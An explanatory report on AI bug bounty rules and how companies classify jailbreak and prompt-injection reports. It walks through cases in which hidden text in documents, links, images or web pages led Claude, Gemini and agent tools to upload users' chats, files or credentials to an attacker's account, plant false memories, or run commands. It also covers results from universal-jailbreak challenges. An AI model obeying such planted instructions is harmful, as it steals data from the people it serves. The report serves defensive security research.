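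The program also covers connectors, which link an agent to services such as email or file storage, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such links. Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, writes that qualifying flaws let someone trick or bypass these systems and cause real harm, for example by acting under another person's account. Researchers who test MCP must also follow the terms of any outside service involved.

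#### Proprietary information

OpenAI accepts reports of model output that reveals proprietary information related to reasoning. Its reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI hides much of this work from users. The rule probably covers prompts that make a model print the hidden steps. OpenAI also accepts reports of vulnerabilities that expose other proprietary information.

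The usual arguments against paying for jailbreaks also apply to the outputs covered by the clause on reasoning. A researcher can trigger such an output in a private session without harming any other user, and OpenAI may have to retrain the model to stop it. OpenAI appears to make an exception because the output harms OpenAI itself. Microsoft makes a comparable exception for the theft of a confidential model.

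#### Account and platform integrity

These clauses cover ways to get around controls on automated use, manipulate the signals OpenAI uses to decide whether to trust an account, or evade a suspension or ban. They resemble the abuse risks in Google's older program. Someone who returns after a ban might not see other people's data or gain special privileges, but can resume the behavior that led to the ban.

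If the flaw gives people features or data beyond their authorized permissions, OpenAI wants the report in the security program instead.

#### Other flaws, case by case

OpenAI may reward a flaw outside these categories if it facilitates a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". In 2023 OpenAI used the fixability argument to exclude model safety issues as a group, but here it makes fixability a condition for each report.

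Under this clause, a researcher should be able to argue that a model problem has a specific fix. The missing filter on spoken requests would be a good candidate, but it is also a jailbreak, and OpenAI excludes jailbreaks.

### Why most jailbreaks remain outside

OpenAI says jailbreaks are out of scope for its Safety Bug Bounty. It also excludes "general content-policy bypasses without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", such as jailbreaks that produce rude language or information easily found with a search engine.

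These statements are not fully consistent, because if every jailbreak is out of scope, OpenAI had no need to limit the later exclusion to bypasses without demonstrable impact. One reading is that a jailbreak with a serious effect and a specific fix could still earn a reward under the case-by-case clause. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* somewhat supports this reading, as it describes the excluded jailbreaks as those that only result in rude language or easily searchable information.

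The stricter reading is more likely, because OpenAI follows its general exclusion by pointing researchers to its private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It seems to want serious jailbreaks reported through those campaigns, where it can choose the participants and the target. A researcher who sends one to the public program may not receive a reward.

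SecurityWeek reports that the rules cover flaws that let someone bypass "abuse protection". Because the rules explicitly exclude jailbreaks, the phrase more likely refers to protections such as limits on automated accounts, though in everyday language it could include jailbreaks.

The case-by-case clause creates another obstacle because it specifies a path to *user* harm, while the most dangerous answers may threaten people who don't use ChatGPT. Read literally, the clause fits a jailbreak that exposes a user to fraud better than one that helps a user hurt a stranger. OpenAI may not intend this, and its staff have discretion over rewards.

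### How reports move between the programs

Researchers don't have to classify every finding correctly. OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams triage submissions to the Safety Bug Bounty and may reroute a report based on its scope and "ownership", presumably meaning the team responsible for the affected system.

If a stranger's hidden text causes the email assistant to send out Ana's files, and the attack works at least half the time, the report belongs in the safety program. If the stranger gets the files because a connector fails to check whose account it is using, the report belongs in the security program, even if the researcher found the failure with a prompt. Some attacks will involve both problems.

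Quinn's press account lists access to data and features beyond a user's permissions as a finding the safety program rewards, but OpenAI's announcement puts it under the security program. OpenAI can reroute reports, so a researcher who follows Quinn's description probably won't lose the chance of a reward.

The choice of program can still affect how much the researcher earns. At launch, the safety program paid up to $7,500, with the highest rewards for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with clear mitigations. The security program's maximum was $100,000. OpenAI did not say in its announcement which program's reward range applies after a report is transferred.

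### Revisions up to December 2026

OpenAI has raised its security rewards twice since 2023, but neither announcement brought jailbreaks into scope. In March 2025, OpenAI raised the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). It also introduced temporary bonuses for reports in chosen categories.

The November 2026 increase reached more researchers. Pogorelec reports that the midpoint of the reward range for findings of medium severity and above is now, on average, more than four times what it was. An exceptional critical finding can now earn up to $172,000 with bonuses. OpenAI pays more for a high-quality report because a reliable demonstration isolates the bug and helps engineers fix it. Its preference for findings it can repair therefore now affects reward size as well as eligibility. Pogorelec mentions no change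 to the exclusion of jailbreaks or to the safety program.

| Date | Change | Public rewards for jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Security bounty opens, with rewards up to $20,000 | Excluded unless there is a separate, verifiable security impact |
| July 2024 | Rules retain the 2023 exclusion and the reason for it | Same exclusion |
| March 2025 | Maximum security reward rises to $100,000 | No change announced |
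| March 2026 | Safety Bug Bounty opens, with rewards up to $7,500 | Excluded, with some ambiguity about case-by-case rewards |
| November 2026 | Security rewards rise again, with larger bonuses | No change reported |

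## Bounties that pay for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public bounties and Anthropic excludes them from its security bounty, but both have offered money for a *universal jailbreak* through separate programs. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden questions instead of just one, and both companies now test for it with questions about biology. In July 2026, OpenAI was offering $50,000 for one through a private program. Anthropic pays up to $35,000.

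### Anthropic's first invitation

Anthropic announced a bounty for universal jailbreaks in August 2024, when it was already paying invited researchers for safety problems in its released models. Its announcement, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, offered up to $15,000 for defeating a safety system the company had not yet released. Anthropic was most concerned about cybersecurity and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A jailbreak would count as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

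Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, says in Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* that many earlier bounties specifically excluded jailbreaks. He adds that people broadly recognize that all current models are "jailbreakable to some extent". If so, a company learns little from one more jailbreak. Anthropic accepted only repeatable jailbreaks that produced a variety of bad outputs, so getting a model to reveal credit card information once, in a way nobody could repeat, would not qualify.

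The system under test used *Constitutional Classifiers*, separate AI models that check Claude's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Engineers can retrain or replace these classifiers without retraining Claude, which partly counters OpenAI's argument that jailbreaks have no direct fix.

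### What the first bounty found

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 800 people applied to join the test, Anthropic invited 405, and an estimated 183 actively took part. Participants tried to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer all ten CBRN questions they were given. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

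To grade the answers, Anthropic first put the same questions to models it had trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. It used their answers to write a rubric for each question, listing the key information a useful answer would contain. A language model then scored each submitted answer against the rubric. An answer passed if it earned at least half the average score of the models used to write the rubric. Participants learned which of their answers had passed and, for most of the program, could resubmit once.

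Anthropic received 113 reports and set aside 28 as inapplicable. None of the other 85 passed all ten questions, though nine passed more than six. The program still paid out $95,000, mostly because rewards rose with the number of questions answered.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the filter had flagged an answer. Participants in a jailbreak bounty had found an ordinary bug that an engineer could fix in one place.

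The rubric also had flaws, since very long answers could score points through length alone and answers about harmless subjects could pass by containing enough of the expected terms. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful participants had mainly exploited the grading. They judged many of the high-scoring answers to be much less useful to an attacker than those from an unguarded model. The choice of questions also mattered. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question, and only four on the hardest.

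The prototype was too strict to release because it would have refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website. Anthropic then built classifiers against chemical-weapons questions. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the new classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points.

In February 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long challenge with eight questions. It offered $20,000 to the first person to pass every level with one universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first to pass them all with several different jailbreaks. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats, and four teams earned a total of $55,000. One of the teams had a universal jailbreak.

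### The later classifier tests

Anthropic (2025) opened another invite-only round in May, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When that round ended, Anthropic moved the participants to the new Claude Opus 4. It also began to accept reports from people who had found universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media or other public sites.

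Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare results for four successive systems. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets passing answers to more than five of eight questions, and as universal if it gets passing answers to all eight.

| Classifier system | Model it guarded | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
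|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap first filter, stronger second filter | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Participants estimated that the four universal jailbreaks against the oldest system took an average of 27 hours each to develop. Attackers had exploited the fact that its output filter checked Claude's answers without the request. Anthropic replaced the input and output filters with one that checks the request and answer together, and the only universal jailbreak against that version took 100 hours. The new filter needed about 50% more compute, so Anthropic put a lighter filter in front and sent only suspicious exchanges to the stronger one. Researchers spent an estimated 1,736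 hours attacking the production version, which also uses signals from inside Claude.

The trend is encouraging, but the final counts are small. At the third system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding only one is weak evidence that the production version is stronger. Cunningham and colleagues also note that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third system, with substantial effort and automated tools, so an unclaimed reward shows only that the people who tried for it didn't succeed.

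Anthropic changed the bounty as well as the filters. For the last two systems, it raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paid more for universal attacks and less for narrower ones, and added a bonus for especially detailed answers. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones and their rubrics for practice. It also stopped giving out general credits for using its models, partly to prevent misuse. When counting queries, it left out users whose requests the classifiers rarely blocked, because they might have joined for free access to Claude.

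Anthropic now runs the bounty continuously. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* limits the bounty to biological questions and offers up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak. Accepted participants get free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced model with its current classifiers. Reports of ordinary software flaws go to the company's security channel instead. Bounty participants tested Claude Fable 5 for more than 1,000 hours before its June 2026 launch without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Value the Markets' *Anthropic Addresses Jailbreak Claims Against Claude Fable 5 AI Model*.

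### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI began offering bounties for universal jailbreaks in July 2025, starting with ChatGPT Agent. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) set ten questions on biology and chemistry. It offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten from a new chat, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers with several prompts. OpenAI could also make smaller awards for partial success.

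Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same rewards for a different model and added a requirement that the winning prompt not trigger OpenAI's moderation. This makes the test more realistic, since a prompt that triggers moderation may be of little use to an attacker.

The next round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. It had five questions, all on biology, and no set prize for answering them with several prompts. To count as universal, a prompt had to get the model to answer only half as many questions as before, although five hard questions may be a harder test than ten easy ones.

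In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned this round into an ongoing private program and doubled the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on July 27. OpenAI said it would tell participants about later changes in scope, so outsiders may not know which model the program now covers.

OpenAI's four announcements contain no figures for participants, hours or successful jailbreaks, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI raised the reward because nobody had won it or because it wanted stronger attempts on a new model.

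### How the conditions answer the objections

Google's objections to buying jailbreaks concerned impact, duplicates and endless supply. Anthropic and OpenAI deal with each of these by restricting what they buy.

Fixed questions let a company define a jailbreak's impact in advance. The company chooses questions whose answers would be dangerous enough to pay for, so a researcher can't earn a reward with rude language or a recipe for something harmless. Anthropic then uses a rubric to measure how much of the dangerous information the jailbreak extracted. Neither step requires the researcher to show harm to another user.

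Universality also partly measures a jailbreak's impact. Sharma and colleagues argue that someone without expertise would need reliable, detailed help with nearly every step of making a weapon. Based on their most successful participant, they assume a jailbreak gets a detailed answer 60% of the time. At that rate, it would get detailed answers to all ten steps of a ten-step process only about 0.6% of the time, if the steps were independent. Their own model also allows for partial answers, and they present it as an illustration because real steps are neither independent nor equally hard.

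There may still be endless jailbreaks, but few work on every question. Restricting the bounty to one named model narrows it further, because an attack that works only on last year's model no longer earns anything. Invitations keep the number of reports manageable, and Anthropic said it started with them so that staff could give timely feedback. They also let a company screen people before encouraging them to seek dangerous information. Anthropic had Claude score the first applicants on ethics as well as skill and effort.

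OpenAI handles duplicates more simply than Anthropic. Under its 2025 and April 2026 rules, only the first universal jailbreak qualified for the full reward, so staff didn't have to decide whether a second one exploited the same weakness. Anthropic pays for each *novel* universal jailbreak, so it still has to make that decision, which Google found difficult. Anthropic's rules leave the decision to its discretion.

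Both companies require a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic forbids participants to publish a jailbreak without its consent even after resolving it, probably because a jailbreak, unlike an ordinary bug, may never be completely fixed. Participants also may not reveal the questions or describe the classifiers. These restrictions keep working attacks from spreading, but they also mean outsiders can't check how hard the questions were or whether the company graded fairly.

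Participants know the questions and can tailor a prompt to them, so a prompt that works on all eight might fail on a ninth. Changing the questions between rounds only partly solves this. Universality is also a better measure of the danger from an attacker who needs help with everything than from a trained biologist who is missing one step. A jailbreak that reliably supplied that step could be very dangerous and still earn only a partial award. And a jailbreak that helps people commit fraud, for example, falls outside a biology bounty.

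### When a narrower jailbreak matters

In June 2026 a jailbreak that was far from universal led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline. Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, barring access by foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored general access to Fable 5 on July 1.

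Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes the finding as minor, because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often. In a separate dispute that month, a researcher shared examples of apparent jailbreaks of Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from elsewhere and the rest contained only public information.

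These disputes were about severity, and Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anthropic proposes to score each jailbreak on four factors: how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on (its universality), how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. Anthropic also invites researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, though its announcement doesn't mention a reward.

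The draft also differs greatly from OpenAI's rules on fixability. Under the draft, staff may raise the severity of a jailbreak that exploits something fundamental and will take a long time to patch, because attackers could keep using it in the meantime.

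## Anthropic's reversal on a data theft report

Anthropic handles jailbreaks and security flaws through separate channels, so whoever opens a new report has to decide which kind it is. In October 2025, Anthropic rejected a report from Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, as a model safety issue. Rehberger had shown that a malicious document could make Claude send a user's private data to an attacker's account. Five days later, Anthropic accepted that the report belonged in the security program.

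### The report and its closure

Anthropic had recently allowed Claude to make network requests from its code interpreter, the sandbox where it runs code for a user. The default setting limited these requests to a short *allowlist* of approved domains, which Anthropic described as package managers (services that supply programmers with ready-made software). But in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger noted that the first domain on the list was Anthropic's own API, which other programs use to access Claude.

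The attack starts when a user asks Claude to summarize a document that contains hidden instructions. Claude follows them, collecting some of the user's data and uploading it to Anthropic's file storage. In Rehberger's demonstration, the data was the user's latest chat. The instructions also supply the attacker's access key, so the file goes to the attacker's account. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* notes that the attack needs network access, which was on by default only for certain plans.

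Rehberger reported this on October 25 through HackerOne, the platform that hosts Anthropic's program. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as "explicitly out of scope" and explained that it considered the problem a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed and published his findings. On October 30 he wrote in an update that Anthropic had confirmed that data exfiltration flaws like this one were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. According to Rehberger, the company attributed the closure to a hiccup in its process.

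If that is right, Anthropic thought its staff had misapplied the rules, not that the rules were wrong. An earlier case supports this. In May 2025 Rehberger reported that text hidden in a file could make Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leak secret keys from a developer's computer. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* says that Anthropic quickly rated the flaw 7.1 out of 10 (high severity) and fixed it in 11 days. The flaw also received a CVE number.

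In both attacks, hidden text hijacked Claude, and the data left by a route Anthropic had approved in advance. The May attack used a list of commands that Claude Code could run without asking the user, and the October attack used the list of approved domains.

### Why both descriptions fit

Claude should have treated the document as material to summarize, but it followed the instructions inside. The reviewer was partly right to call this a model safety issue, because the model failed, and one that reliably ignored such instructions would have stopped the attack.

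The product also let a file move from one customer's session to an attacker's account. The attacker had no right to that data, so the finding meets the usual definition of a security vulnerability. It would also pass Microsoft's test for Copilot reports, since the attacker harmed another user and crossed the boundary between two accounts.

The theft happened only because Claude followed the hidden text and the sandbox accepted an account other than the user's. Preventing either failure would have stopped the theft, so reviewers can't classify the report by looking for a single cause. They will see a misbehaving model if they focus on how the attack began, but stolen data if they focus on the result.

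Rehberger argued for the security label with this distinction: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." The distinction fits his report but is too broad for bounty rules, because someone who jailbreaks Claude to get dangerous instructions is also an adversary, and Anthropic treats jailbreaks as a safety matter. Rehberger's case differs because the adversary was attacking a user.

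Anthropic's rules made the mistake easy to make. The version in force that October, preserved in the program's revision history (Anthropic, 2026), excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and "content issues with model prompts and responses". The second exclusion fits the report poorly, because the harm came from where the file went rather than from anything Claude wrote. The first describes a research method, one Rehberger had certainly used, since he kept changing his document until Claude followed the instructions in it. Read literally, that exclusion would cover almost every indirect prompt injection, whatever the attacker stole with it. But Anthropic kept discretion over all its exclusions, so its staff could accept the report without changing the rules.

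Anthropic's documentation may also have misled the reviewer. The company warned there that Claude could be tricked into sending information to malicious third parties. It advised users to watch Claude, stop it if it used data unexpectedly, and report problems with the thumbs-down button, the kind of channel companies use for complaints about model behavior.

Rehberger argued that people might reasonably assume a setting called "Package managers only" was safe. His argument is stronger than the possible objection that Anthropic had disclosed the risk and users had accepted it. A general warning about data theft doesn't tell users that this restrictive-sounding default lets Claude upload their files to someone else's account.

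### Where a fix could go

Anthropic could train Claude to recognize hidden instructions more often. Claude already recognized some of them. Rehberger's attack worked on his first try, but Claude then refused it for a long time, partly because an access key in the text looked suspicious. He eventually found a wording that worked.

Rehberger suggested that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. This network restriction would work however the attack was worded. An engineer could make the change in one place and test it, so the finding would qualify even under OpenAI's argument about fixability. But the change would close only one route, and Rehberger thought other approved domains might allow similar attacks.

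The remaining options are in the interface, where users could switch off network access, approve only particular domains, or watch what Claude was doing. Watching is a weak defense because people often ask for a summary so they don't have to read the document closely. A confirmation step before each upload would be stronger, though people get used to clicking "approve". Anthropic later found that Claude Code users accepted about 93% of permission requests.

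Who should receive a report depends partly on which fixes are available. If only retraining could help, a company would have some reason to send the report to the people who train the model. Here a modest change to ordinary software would have stopped the theft, so security engineers probably needed to see the report. The document that fooled Claude was also useful to the model's trainers, and Anthropic could have given it to both teams.

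### The same route in Cowork

In January 2026 Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work that can use files in a folder the user chooses. Two days later the security company PromptArmor showed that the upload route also worked in Cowork. Willison (2026), a software developer who often writes about AI security, covered the finding on January 14.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an attack in which the victim connects Cowork to a folder of confidential real estate documents, then uploads a file that looks like instructions for analyzing property. Hidden text in the file makes Cowork send a loan estimate to the attacker's Anthropic account without asking for approval. The estimate contains financial figures and partial Social Security numbers.

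PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It then tested Claude Opus 4.5, which is known to resist injections better, and used the same route to steal customer records in a different scenario with a malicious integration guide. The second test makes it harder to blame the theft on a weak model.

According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw but not fixed it. So the reversal had changed the status of Rehberger's report, but eleven weeks later the flaw remained, and Anthropic had meanwhile built another product with the same problem.

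Anthropic did warn that Cowork carried unusual risks. It advised people not to give Cowork access to sensitive files and to look out for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison thought it unfair to expect this of people who don't program. PromptArmor agreed, noting that Anthropic also encouraged people to let Cowork organize their desktops. This objection seems stronger for Cowork than for Claude Code, whose users are mostly developers and can at least read the commands.

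The route also remained open in ordinary Claude chats. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes an attack that the security company Oasis Security published on March 18. Like the CoSnitch attack on Copilot, it begins with a link that carries the attacker's prompt. The link opens Claude with a message already typed in. Part of the message is invisible to the user, but Claude reads all of it once the user presses Enter. In the hidden part, the attacker tells Claude to search the user's past conversations and use the attacker's key to upload what it finds.

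Oasis also found that an attacker could abuse a redirect on Anthropic's website to run a search advertisement that displayed a genuine Claude address and sent victims to the link. Anthropic fixed the invisible text first, which closed one way of getting instructions into Claude but not the way of getting data out. Nearly five months after Rehberger's report, Luz wrote that Anthropic was still addressing the upload route and the redirect.

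### Anthropic's account of the gap

In May 2026, Anthropic explained the Cowork flaw in *How we contain Claude across products*. The company credited an unnamed third party and described the same attack: a malicious file in the user's folder, an attacker's key, and an upload to Anthropic's API. Willison recognized the attack as the one he had covered in January. Anthropic didn't mention Rehberger or the report it had closed in October.

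Anthropic couldn't remove its API from the allowlist because Cowork needs it to function. The software enforcing the list checked each request's destination and allowed any request to an approved domain. As Anthropic puts it, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The company had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but it now argues that approving a domain also gives Claude access to every function available there, including, in this case, uploads to any Anthropic account.

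The fix is close to what Rehberger had proposed. Cowork runs Claude's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept separate from the rest of the user's system. Anthropic placed a checkpoint inside the virtual machine that lets a request reach the API only if it carries the session's own credential, so it blocks requests that use an attacker's key. The check has to happen there because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork requests from any other use of the API. Anthropic describes this fix only for Cowork and gives no date.

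The account also supports classifying such attacks as security problems. Anthropic divides agent risks into user misuse, model misbehavior, and outside attacks, and it counts prompt injection as an outside attack. It also identifies its own allowlist software as the part that failed in what it calls its "most consequential incident". Seven months earlier, Anthropic had rejected a report of the same weakness within an hour.

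Anthropic goes too far when it writes that defenses in the model couldn't have helped because there was nothing unusual for them to catch. Claude repeatedly refused Rehberger's document because something in it looked unusual. A more careful conclusion is that these defenses help but can't be the only protection. Anthropic's own figures support this conclusion. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers got past Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when they could adapt their attack over 100 attempts.

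Anthropic's statement fits another incident better. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The user had supplied the instructions, so Claude had little reason to treat them as someone else's. Outside researchers couldn't have run this test, because Anthropic forbids them to phish its employees and excludes social engineering findings from its security program.

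### How the rules changed

Rehberger sent his report to a vulnerability disclosure program, so being in scope meant Anthropic would look into the flaw and try to fix it, not that he would earn a reward. The company revised the program's rules several times before replacing the program with a public bounty.

| Date | Main change | Treatment of models |
|---|---|---|
| August 6, 2024 | First version, with short general rules | Not mentioned |
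| September 3, 2024 | New rules covering "technical vulnerabilities" | Adversarial testing and content issues excluded |
| September 27, 2024 | Researchers must use HackerOne email addresses for test accounts | Same exclusions |
| October 25, 2024 | New email address for jailbreak reports | Same exclusions |
| February 14, 2025 | Support for researchers' right to publish | Same exclusions |
| October 7, 2025 | Researchers must confirm that a report is their own work | Same exclusions |
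| February 23, 2026 | Working demonstration required | Same exclusions |
| May 7, 2026 | Disclosure program closes and reports move to the public bounty | Content and responses excluded, with no mention of adversarial testing |

Rehberger's report would have fit the first version of the rules better than any later one. That version excluded attacks that researchers could carry out only on themselves, unless they showed a way to attack a different user. It also excluded attacks that required the victim to do something unlikely. Rehberger had shown how to attack another user, and asking Claude to summarize a document is an ordinary thing for a victim to do. The doubt about his report arose only after Anthropic added exclusions written for AI.

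Those exclusions kept the same wording for 20 months, including after the reversal. When Anthropic revised the rules in February 2026, it added a requirement for working demonstrations but did not state that it accepted reports of data exfiltration through prompt injection. Researchers had to learn that such reports were in scope from Rehberger's blog or the press.

Anthropic's public bounty now focuses on vulnerabilities in "our infrastructure and code" and no longer excludes adversarial testing of its models, so a researcher's method no longer seems to disqualify a finding. The allowlist software that failed in Cowork is code, so a report like Rehberger's should now qualify.

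But neither the old rules nor the new ones mention prompt injection. The bounty still excludes issues "related to model content and responses", and it is unclear whether an action Claude takes after reading a malicious document counts as a response. The separate bounty for universal jailbreaks doesn't cover such actions.

The theft of Ana's files through her email assistant would be harder to classify than Rehberger's finding. An engineer could trace his finding to a list that allowed too much, but Ana's mail software correctly carries out a request from an assistant she has authorized. If Anthropic made the assistant, a reviewer might find no flaw in its code. Anthropic's statement to Rehberger that data exfiltration was in scope would support accepting the report, but a narrow reading of "infrastructure and code" would not. Adding that October statement to the rules would make them easier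 to apply.

Anthropic also treats products in preview or beta as "non-core" for their first month. The rules don't define the term, but it probably means a lower reward. PromptArmor published its Cowork attack two days after the preview opened, so under the current rules, a report made then would have been non-core. A lower reward would give researchers less reason to test a new agent in the weeks when its makers know least about how it can fail.

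As of June 2026, Anthropic had not revised its bounty rules since May 7. Its later decisions give some idea of how it applies them.

### Decisions after the reversal

Anthropic seems to care more about whether data is lost than whether there is a victim. In March 2026, Rehberger reported that he could plant false memories in Claude. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* describes an image that contains a puzzle and hidden text. When a user asks Claude to analyze the image, Claude may record that the user is a 43-year-old NASA astronaut named Neo. This worked in five of ten attempts, even though Claude noticed something suspicious every time.

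Before the public bounty opened, Anthropic closed the report as a safety issue and suggested that Rehberger send it to the address for model problems. He did, and says he never received a reply. The attack makes a lasting change to someone else's account, so it would probably have met Google's 2023 criteria for prompt injection. But the attacker receives no data, and there is no equivalent of the overly broad allowlist, because Claude is supposed to be able to save memories.

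In July 2026, Willison wrote about another leak, found by Ayush Paul. Anthropic had restricted Claude's tool for reading web pages so that an attacker couldn't make it put private data into a web address and visit it. Paul found that Claude could still follow links on pages it had already opened. A malicious site could offer a link for each letter of the alphabet and have Claude spell out what it knew about the user by following them. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer.

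Anthropic paid no reward, saying it had already found the flaw itself. It then stopped the tool from following those links. Paul's attack depended on persuading Claude just as much as Rehberger's had, but this time Anthropic's reason for not paying was unrelated to model safety.

A company can also reject a report without calling it a safety issue. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Rehberger showed later that summer that a web page could lead Claude Code to run an attacker's code, and Anthropic told him the behavior was working as designed.

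## Google Antigravity and the exclusion of known issues

A researcher can report a real security vulnerability that lets an attacker steal a victim's data and still earn nothing because it is a *known issue*, meaning the company already knew about it. Google has excluded known issues from its AI rewards since it published its first AI criteria in October 2023.

The exclusion drew attention in November 2025, when Google released Antigravity, a code editor whose AI agents write code, run commands and browse the web. Within about a week, researchers had shown several ways to steal data from its users or run an attacker's commands on their computers. Google put both kinds of attack on a public list of known issues, which made reports about them ineligible for a reward.

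### What researchers found in the first week

Google based Antigravity on Windsurf, an existing AI code editor whose code it had licensed for about $2.4 billion. Rehberger, whose report on Claude's upload flaw Anthropic had wrongly closed a month earlier, had told Windsurf about several vulnerabilities in May 2025. He wanted to know whether Google had fixed them. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* gives his answer, which is no, and describes five problems:

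- By default, the model decides whether a command is safe enough to run without asking the user. Rehberger hid instructions in a source file that made it download and run a script.
- Gemini, Google's model, follows instructions written in invisible characters, so a developer who checks the file sees nothing wrong.
- Antigravity never asks for approval before an agent uses a tool connected through MCP.
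- An agent can read a file of secret keys and send the contents out by opening a web address.
- It can also send them out by loading an image from an address that contains them.

The second problem is the closest to model behavior. Rehberger says he first reported it when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, and that every product built on Gemini inherits it. The other problems mostly concern what the software lets a misled model do. The models refused some of Rehberger's commands, but he found wordings that worked on both Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and he argues that a model's refusal is only a suggestion, not a security boundary.

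PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a longer attack. A developer asks Antigravity for help connecting an application to Oracle's business software and gives it an online guide. The guide contains instructions in tiny type for Gemini to collect code and cloud credentials and pass them to a supposed visualization tool. Antigravity's default settings stop its file reader from opening the credentials file, so Gemini prints the file with a terminal command. A browser agent then visits a web address containing the stolen data. Antigravity restricts this browser to approved sites, but the default list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and see the requests sent to it. Anthropic's allowlist had a similar weakness.

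Google invited researchers to send more reports and promised public updates while it worked on fixes, according to Analytics Insight's *Google’s Antigravity Faces Security Warnings Within 24 Hours of Launch*. Antigravity's two known issues were that manipulated content could cause data exfiltration and could lead an agent to run commands.

### "Intended behavior"

Another researcher, who posts as P1njc70r, had also reported the image leak. Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, quotes P1njc70r as saying that Google knew of the problem and "flagged my report as intended behavior".

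The reviewer's label of "intended behavior" is hard to reconcile with Google's list of known issues. By calling the leak a known issue, Google accepted that it was a flaw, and it said it was working on a fix, which intended behavior would not need. Perhaps the reviewer was judging the feature and the people who wrote the list were judging the attack. Antigravity loads images in its replies by design, and the leak occurs because an attacker can choose the image's address. The reviewer may also have picked the nearest available label before the list existed.

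The label doesn't always determine the reward. *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026), a collection of one researcher's reports to Google, includes a way to disguise the address a Gmail user is about to email. ndevtk marks it "Awarded $500, WAI". In bug reports, WAI usually stands for "working as intended", so Google seems to have paid for a finding it didn't consider a malfunction.

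For users, "intended" is the worse of the two answers because it includes no promise of a fix. Anthropic gave Rehberger much the same answer about his 2026 attack on Claude Code, which The Next Web reports worked in up to 80% of his attempts.

### How Google's AI rules changed

Apart from being known, most of the Antigravity findings look like the kind of thing Google pays for.

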